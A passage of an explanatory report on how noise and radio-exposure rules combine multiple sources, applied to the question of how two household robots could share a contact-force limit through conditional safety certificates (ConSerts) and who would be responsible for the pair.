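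Limits on single machines would not control a worker's total noise exposure. Ten machines that each produce 77 dB(A) at the worker's position together produce 87 dB(A), although each alone would be below the lowest threshold.

The noise reduction from earmuffs counts when exposure is checked against the 87 dB(A) limit, but not against the lower thresholds. A pair that cuts noise by 15 decibels would bring the noise from the two machines down to 72 dB(A) at the ear, well within the limit, but the employer would still have to take steps to reduce the noise itself.

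### The employer measures and acts

Workers may be exposed to more noise than the makers' figures indicate if they stand closer than the makers assumed or beside a wall that reflects the sound. The European Union therefore makes the employer responsible for assessing the noise and, if necessary, measuring it. Competent people must do this work, and any samples must represent the worker's personal exposure. The employer must consider the makers' noise figures, among other things, and keep the assessment up to date, particularly after a significant change, such as the arrival of a loud new machine.

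If the exposure is above the limit, the employer must reduce it immediately, find out why it happened and change the protective measures so that it doesn't happen again. The employer could buy a quieter machine, put up a screen or shorten the time a worker spends in the noisy area. Nobody has to decide which of the two 84 dB(A) machines is at fault, and both makers may have complied with every rule.

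The employer must also consider some combinations that the directive gives no way to calculate. For example, the employer must pay attention, "as far as technically achievable", to how noise interacts with vibration and with chemicals at work that damage hearing. A law on robots could likewise require the operator of a care home to consider the combined effect of two robots touching one resident, even before anyone has agreed on a formula for calculating it.

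### Four transmitters around a roof terrace

Radio waves can heat body tissue, so the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits people's exposure to them. When several sources expose someone at the same time, the rules that the FCC (2020) published count them together. The limits vary with frequency, which means that the raw exposures can't simply be added and compared with one number. Instead, each exposure is a fraction of its own limit, and the fractions must not add up to more than 1:

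E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

E is the exposure from one transmitter at a particular spot, and L is the limit at that transmitter's frequency. The FCC uses a version of this sum to decide whether a site can skip a detailed evaluation. For a transmitter not yet evaluated, that version compares power with a threshold instead of exposure with a limit.

The table shows an example of a public roof terrace with four transmitters nearby. The limits are the general-public ones from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits*, in milliwatts per square centimetre averaged over up to 30 minutes. The exposures are invented.

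| Transmitter | Limit (mW/cm²) | Exposure (mW/cm²) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM radio, 100 MHz | 0.2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Mobile phone antenna, 750 MHz | 0.5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Mobile phone antenna, 2,000 MHz | 1.0 | 0.16 | 16% |
| Microwave link, 11,000 MHz | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3% |

Each transmitter is well within its own limit, but together they reach 109%, so the terrace doesn't comply.

### Who has to turn the power down

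Section 1.1307 of the federal rules, as revised by the FCC (2020), makes this the shared responsibility of every licensee whose transmitter contributes more than 5% of the limit at that spot. On the terrace, the radio station and both phone companies share it, but the operator of the microwave link does not. The percentage refers to power, which rises with the square of the field strength, so a transmitter whose field is 20% of the field-strength limit contributes only 4%.

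Because of the 5% threshold, the FCC does not have to pursue trivial contributors. However, 25 transmitters at 4.5% each would together exceed the limit, and none of their licensees would be responsible under this rule. Few sites are likely to have that many transmitters just below the threshold.

Suppose the 2,000 MHz antenna was installed last, and the terrace complied before that, with a total of 93%. If the evidence shows that a new or modified transmitter pushed a compliant site over the limit, the FCC holds that transmitter's licensee solely responsible. The licensee could cut the antenna's contribution from 16% to 7%, or arrange for the building's owner to lock the terrace. But a new licensee that discovers an old violation doesn't take over responsibility for it from the companies already there. Licensees must also share the technical information needed for joint compliance and tell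 each other about evaluations that suggest a problem.

The FCC enforces the rule. In *RFR Compliance is a Shared Responsibility*, the communications lawyer Cary Tepper (2015) describes an Oregon radio station on a shared tower that had to pay a $10,000 fine because it contributed at least 5% to an excess.

The FCC is rewriting the environmental rules that contain this section. Its draft order, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), keeps the 5% threshold and states that the exposure limits also apply to transmitters that need no environmental review. It delays the changes to section 1.1307 indefinitely. The commissioners approved the order on 30 September, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026).

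### Two phones in one room

Unlike the antennas around the terrace, two people's phones have no fixed position relative to each other, and the FCC decided not to routinely require adding up the contributions from such sources.

The maker of a phone has to add up the transmitters inside it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiofrequency radiation exposure evaluation* takes the same approach to mobile devices, which people normally use at least 20 cm from the body. If humanoid A has Wi-Fi and mobile phone transmitters that operate together, its maker counts both, but not the transmitters in humanoid B. The two robots in the Chicago flat would therefore get separate evaluations, even though a method for adding up radio sources exists.

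The FCC gave two reasons. First, there was no way to calculate the total when the devices could be in any position, and nobody who commented on the proposal had suggested one. Second, exposure drops quickly with distance, so the device nearest the body matters far more than the rest. The spots where two devices heat the body most are very unlikely to overlap, and the FCC expected the devices to add little to the body's total.

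The practical reason also applies to household robots, since A and B can stand anywhere in the flat, but the physical reason doesn't apply. If one robot pushes on a resident's shoulder and the other on the lower back, both pushes affect the resident's balance even though they land in different places. A robot also has to touch the resident to push, so distance doesn't make the second push negligible.

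The radio rules also set a whole-body limit. For the general public, it is 0.08 watts per kilogram, alongside a local limit of 1.6 watts per kilogram in any one gram of tissue (higher for hands, feet and ears). ISO's 2016 limits on contact force are all local. A whole-body limit for robots might cap the total sideways push on a person, which would give an assessor a number to compare two pushes against.

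The FCC may have to reconsider the case of people surrounded by many devices. A federal appeals court sent three questions from the FCC's 2019 decision back to the agency, which asked for comments on them in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Wireless Roundup (October 2026)* (2026). One of the subjects is the "ubiquity of wireless devices". That doesn't necessarily put the decision about separate devices in doubt, but it is hard to discuss the ubiquity of devices without also discussing that decision.

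### Trying the same sum on contact forces

The fraction method passes the two 40 N pushes from the earlier examples, even though the resident falls over. Each push uses 29% of the 140 N limit for steady force on the chest, so the total is 57%.

The rule works better with a limit for balance. If that limit is the 57 N at which an adult can start to tip, each push uses 70% of it, and the total of 140% correctly fails. But if the robots push from opposite sides at the same height, the total is still 140%, even though the pushes cancel out and the resident stays standing. A rule that ignores direction would be cautious in this case, perhaps too cautious for a robot that steadies someone from both sides.

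The sum fails more seriously for robots that aren't pushing. A switched-off machine makes no noise and a switched-off transmitter exposes nobody, but a robot standing still behind the resident can turn the other robot's bump into a clamp. It would still add 0% to the sum, so under a 5% rule its maker would have no share of the responsibility.

Averaging over time is also a poor fit for contact force. Noise law averages exposure over eight hours, and radio law over up to 30 minutes. A 280 N bump to the chest that lasts half a second averages about 0.08 N over half an hour, but that figure is meaningless because the time without contact doesn't lessen the injury. A closer equivalent is the noise directive's separate limit on peak sound pressure, 200 pascals, which a single bang can exceed. A force rule would mainly need to limit peak force, with some additional limit for long holds.

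An engineer can take a meter to the empty terrace and measure the exposure a visitor would receive. But contact force can't be measured until contact happens, and it depends on the person's posture and what is behind them. An engineer surveying an empty kitchen could record where the robots can reach and how hard each can push, but not the force on a resident leaning over the sink.

Unlike drills and antennas, robots could share the technical information themselves, by exchanging force readings during the contact. But without direction and posture, those readings wouldn't be enough to tell whether the resident was about to fall.

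### A home has no employer or licensee

Both regimes leave the adding up to someone other than the exposed person. At work, the employer has to work out the total noise exposure and reduce it. At a transmitter site, the FCC knows the licensees and can fine them. The operator of a warehouse or care home could do the employer's job for robots, but a private home normally has nobody to do it. If an agency sends a carer to the flat, noise law protects the carer, who is at work, but not the resident in the same room.

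The newcomer rule is harder to apply to robots than to broadcasters. It would make humanoid B's maker responsible if B arrived after A and the pair exceeded a limit that A alone met. A broadcaster can survey a tower before it applies for a licence, but B's maker can't inspect every customer's kitchen. B could do some of this checking itself by looking for other robots during setup, and it could keep its force low if it found one it couldn't communicate with.

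The FCC also treats a modified transmitter like a new one, which would complicate a robot version of the rule because household robots may get new software every few weeks. If A's maker sends out an update the month after B arrives, A becomes the most recently modified machine, and responsibility could pass back and forth between the makers with each update. To avoid this, the robot rule would have to count only changes that affect force or movement near people.

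The declared value is easier to apply to robots. A robot's maker could state the maximum force with which it can push and how it behaves when it stops, much as a drill's maker states how much noise it makes. The operator of a care home could use this information, but in a private home someone would still have to take on that task, unless regulators set the limit for each robot low enough to allow for a second robot.

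For the adult who tips at 57 N, that would mean about 28 N of sideways push per robot. Three robots together could still exceed 57 N, and 28 N is enough to tip a small child. The limit also couldn't apply to every task, because robots that lift a resident out of bed have to exert far more force. It would be most useful for accidental contact, where a robot doesn't need to push hard.

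## Safety certificates that combine when machines meet

A fixed limit of 28 N per robot would apply even while the other robot was charging in the hall. Robots would be more useful if they could push harder when alone and less hard near another robot, but then something would have to check that their limits are compatible each time they met. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering research institute, has developed a method for this kind of check, mostly for farm machines, trucks, factory equipment and drones.

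Each machine carries a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, that lists in software-readable form what the machine guarantees and what it needs from other machines. When machines meet, their software compares the lists. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces the idea to John Rushby, who proposed "just-in-time" certification in 2007 and a year later called it run-time certification, in which part of the certification happens while the system operates. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE set out ConSerts in 2013.

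### A tractor and a baler from different makers

*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a farmer with a tractor from one company and a round baler from another. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering to drive it along the row of cut crop and stop it to eject each bale. When the paper first appeared, in 2015, such products worked only with pairs of machines that both makers had analysed together. Analysing every possible pair is as impractical for farm machines as for China's 330 humanoid models.

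The baler's maker starts with an ordinary hazard analysis of the whole job. One hazard is that the tractor moves off by itself when it should be stationary. Preventing this requires a higher reliability level near houses, where bystanders are more likely, than in remote fields. The maker then defines three guarantees. One allows full automation anywhere, and another allows it only in certain areas. The third is a default that the baler can always give but that rules out automatic steering and automatic starts from a standstill.

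The two better guarantees have conditions. A demand is a safety property that another machine has to provide, such as the tractor not moving off by itself. Run-time evidence is a yes-or-no check during operation, such as whether the GPS position is far from any houses. The maker connects these conditions with AND and OR. In simplified form, the baler's certificate might contain this rule:

full automation = tractor guarantees no unwanted start AND baler's own checks pass

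Schneider and colleagues point out that a combination of safe components isn't automatically safe, so demands alone aren't enough. Run-time evidence can therefore also describe the combination.

The evaluation starts with the machines that need nothing from others. The tractor checks its own evidence, works out which of its guarantees currently hold and passes them to the baler. The baler compares them with its demands and uses the best guarantee whose conditions are all true.

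People still do most of the safety work. Schneider and colleagues want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue each ConSert after checking the safety argument by hand. The software checks only the conditions that nobody could check in advance. A certification body could therefore assess a machine, and the conditions for using it safely alongside others, without ever having seen those other machines.

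ConSerts are a first step towards a digital dependability identity, a larger file that contains a machine's hazard analyses, failure models and safety argument. The maker keeps this file up to date as long as the machine is in use.

### Checks before and during operation

Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, from its handbook on ConSerts, describes two checks. When someone puts a group of machines together, software checks whether their certificates are compatible in principle. For example, a guarantee of at most 50 N of force meets a demand for at most 70 N, but a guarantee of at most 100 N does not. Once the machines are running, a monitor in each one keeps collecting evidence and sends out the guarantees that currently hold. Evidence with an unknown value counts as false, so a sensor that stops reporting leads to a weaker guarantee.

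The handbook's main example is a robot arm that picks parts from boxes on a bench while a person brings and removes the boxes. A laser scanner guarantees a minimum time before anyone could reach the arm, assuming people move at 1.6 m/s. If the scanner covers 80 cm more than it needs for its own reaction time, the guaranteed time is 0.5 seconds. If the arm takes 0.7 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.4 seconds from reduced speed, the guarantee covers only the reduced speed, so the arm slows down. A health and safety engineer also has to approve the installation, and this approval counts as run-time evidence.

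The example includes a force limit of 140 N for a hand caught between the gripper and the table, but this is a fixed setting in one robot. The machines exchange guarantees about time, not force. In *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) automatically generated monitoring software from such certificates and showed that this was feasible in a case of robot-assisted manufacturing.

### A safe distance between two trucks

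*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies ConSerts to two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A human drives the lead truck, and software controls the speed of the follower. The distance between the trucks isn't a property of either one, so the engineers first define safety for the pair and then divide the requirements between the trucks. The combined force of two robots would need the same treatment for the same reason.

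To follow at the shortest distance, the following truck needs a communication delay below 300 milliseconds, a reliable measurement of its own speed, and a guarantee that the lead truck's reported speed is off by no more than 2 km/h. If one of the lead truck's sensors fails, the lead truck can only guarantee an error of at most 4 km/h, and the following truck switches to a weaker guarantee. If the conditions for the weaker guarantee aren't met either, the trucks can't drive as a pair.

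Reich and colleagues give the follower overall responsibility for safety because only the follower can bring the pair into a safe state if the radio link fails. Engineers can use this reasoning in practice to decide which of two machines that meet on the road has overall responsibility.

### Drones with a hot battery and false messages

SESAME, an EU research project on safe multi-robot systems, extended these ideas to robots from 2021 to 2023. It developed an executable version of the digital dependability identity that monitors the robots, diagnoses faults and triggers a response. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists five planned applications in healthcare, inspection, farming and manufacturing.

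*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three drones searching for people after a disaster. ConSerts combined each drone's navigation and reliability data to decide whether it should continue, hold its position, return or land. A mission-level decision then determined whether the remaining drones could take over its tasks. The default was an emergency landing or a return to base.

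In one test, a drone's battery overheated and its charge fell suddenly from 80% to 40%. The drone went back for a new battery without the SESAME software but finished its mission with it, and availability was about 91% instead of 80%. However, the software let the drone keep flying until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%. A robot holding a person should let go safely long before that, so higher availability doesn't necessarily mean greater safety.

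In another test, an attacker sent false messages that pulled a drone off course. The security software detected the attack, and ConSerts triggered a procedure in which another drone helped the affected one land without GPS. This result is encouraging for household robots because it shows that certificates can respond to attacks as well as broken parts, although the drones never touched anyone. PAL Robotics also deployed a team of mobile robots in a hospital environment for SESAME, but none of the sources examined here reports a test in which two robots touched the same person.

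There is also little sign of certification. The partner list in SESAME's *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021) includes universities, robot companies and users, but no body that certifies product safety. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems* lists no certificate among the project's results. The developers of ConSerts have reported acceptance in industrial projects that involved certification bodies, but none of the sources examined here names a body that accepted a ConSert for robots in contact with people. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) still describes practical uses of dynamic safety cases, a related kind of safety argument, as scarce.

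### Illustration: a shared force budget for two robots

None of these projects used ConSerts to share a contact force between robots, so the following example is invented. Humanoids A and B each carry the same certificate, which has three guarantees.

| Guarantee about steady force on a person | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| At most 140 N | Force control works, and no other robot can reach this person |
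| At most 70 N | Force control works |
| No deliberate contact | None |

When A is alone with the resident, it can push with up to 140 N, the 2016 limit for steady force on the chest. When B comes within reach, each robot's limit drops to 70 N. If both then press on the same part of the chest, the total is at most 140 N instead of 280 N.

The lower limit has to be the default, so the table lets A use the higher limit only when it has positive evidence that it is alone. If 140 N were the default and A lowered it only after a message from B, a radio failure could leave both robots at 140 N.

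If each robot instead demanded a guarantee of 70 N from the other, neither could join the group, because the handbook's procedure adds a machine only if machines already in the group meet its demands. The farm example avoids this because the baler depends on the tractor but not vice versa. Two household robots have no such order, so it is simpler for each to rely on its own evidence, or for a separate program to collect guarantees from both.

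### What the budget requires

Each robot has to detect the other early enough. Suppose A's monitor samples ten times a second and goes by the majority of its last three readings, so it needs two changed readings, which can take 0.2 seconds. If A then takes 0.3 seconds to reduce its force, the full response takes up to 0.5 seconds, during which B's hand can travel 25 cm at 0.5 m/s. A's readings therefore have to start changing when B is still at least 25 cm from being able to touch the resident.

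Robot A's cameras may not see robot B behind the resident's back. Messages from B would help, but A has to know that they are genuine. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains that a cryptographic certificate links a digital key to an identity. The certificate can prove that a message came from B, but B's force reading could still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, found few studies on protecting the software that carries robots' messages.

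The robots also need to measure force the same way. Suppose both certificates give a limit of 70 N, but A's limit covers its total push while B's applies to each of its two hands. The certificates would appear to match, yet the robots could together press with 210 N. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define such terms for each industry.

If B stops communicating, A needs a safe response. A truck can drop back, but a humanoid that cuts its power may fall on the resident. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid has to keep working to stay balanced, even when standing still. In the conventional industrial system used for comparison, two switches cut the power, with a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid, a wireless signal and the robot's own balancing software replace those switches,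 and nobody has established a failure rate for them. The onboard computer isn't safety-rated either. A's maker could write "at most 70 N" in a certificate but would have trouble proving that the robot can stay within that limit.

### Pushes within the budget that cause a fall

The budget protects the resident's chest but not their balance, so it would still allow the two 40 N pushes that tip the resident over in the earlier examples. Even one robot pushing with 70 N could tip them over.

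A better certificate would include a separate guarantee for sideways force, and the robots would have to exchange the direction as well as the size of each force. Each robot's force limit would also have to depend on the number of robots. Three robots at 70 N each could put 210 N on the chest, so each would have to drop to about 47 N when the third arrived.

### When one robot has no certificate

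Many robots in homes will be too old or too cheap to carry a ConSert. If only A has one, A can drop to 70 N while B continues at 140 N, for a total of 210 N. To keep the total at 140 N, A would have to stop pushing.

Robot A can treat every unknown robot as the worst case and refuse to start a lift near one. This is reasonable before the lift, but if robot B comes in when the resident is already halfway out of bed, letting go would be dangerous. A would have to lower the resident gently while B might still be pushing. The rule could also make A much less useful in a home with a robot vacuum, unless A can reliably tell a vacuum from a robot with arms.

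### One fault in both robots

The budget assumes that at least one robot is working properly. Suppose each robot's force control fails dangerously 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the level d figure from the draft industrial standard. If the failures are independent, the chance that both robots fail in the same hour is about 2 in ten trillion. If both depend on a shared program that fails at the same rate, the chance is about 4 in ten million, more than two million times higher. An attacker who takes over an app that controls both robots could also make them fail together.

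A good defence is a force limit inside each robot that no message can raise. If A and B each have a separate safety controller that never allows more than 140 N, an attacker who takes over both main computers could still press on a person's chest with 280 N, but not with the motors' full strength. Fixing the limit at 70 N would keep the total to 140 N, but would make each robot weaker even when it is alone. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a separate safety system of this general kind that monitors a robot and intervenes when it breaks a safety rule. The paper doesn't formally prove that the robot and its monitor are safe as a whole, so it can't prove this for a pair of robots.

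Each robot can also protect the resident by watching them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that calculates the space each part of a person's body could occupy in the next moments, allowing for uncertainty, so that the robot can check its movements against it. The robot needs no messages from a second robot to do this. The method could help if B knocks the resident towards A, as long as the predictions cover people who are being pushed, but it doesn't help if A is standing still behind the resident and blocking their escape. Certification to ISO 13849-1 would also require an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures.

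### Who answers for the pair

Each ConSert has an issuer, but no issuer has assessed the particular pair in the flat. In Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, the systems meet "as equals", which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In the farm example, Schneider and colleagues assume manufacturers have agreed that the application's maker, in this case the baler's maker, is responsible. In the robot arm example, a health and safety engineer approves the installation. A home has no such engineer, and humanoid makers would first have to reach an agreement like the one in the farm example.

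If a company sold a program that collected both robots' guarantees and set their force limits, that company would be a natural choice to hold responsibility, especially in the EU, where the program could count as a safety component. Without such a program, the makers could apply the rule used for the trucks and give responsibility to the robot that can reach a safe state by itself. This works if A can step away from the resident. During a joint lift, it works only if one robot can hold the resident alone, so the makers would have to refuse joint lifts when neither is strong enough.
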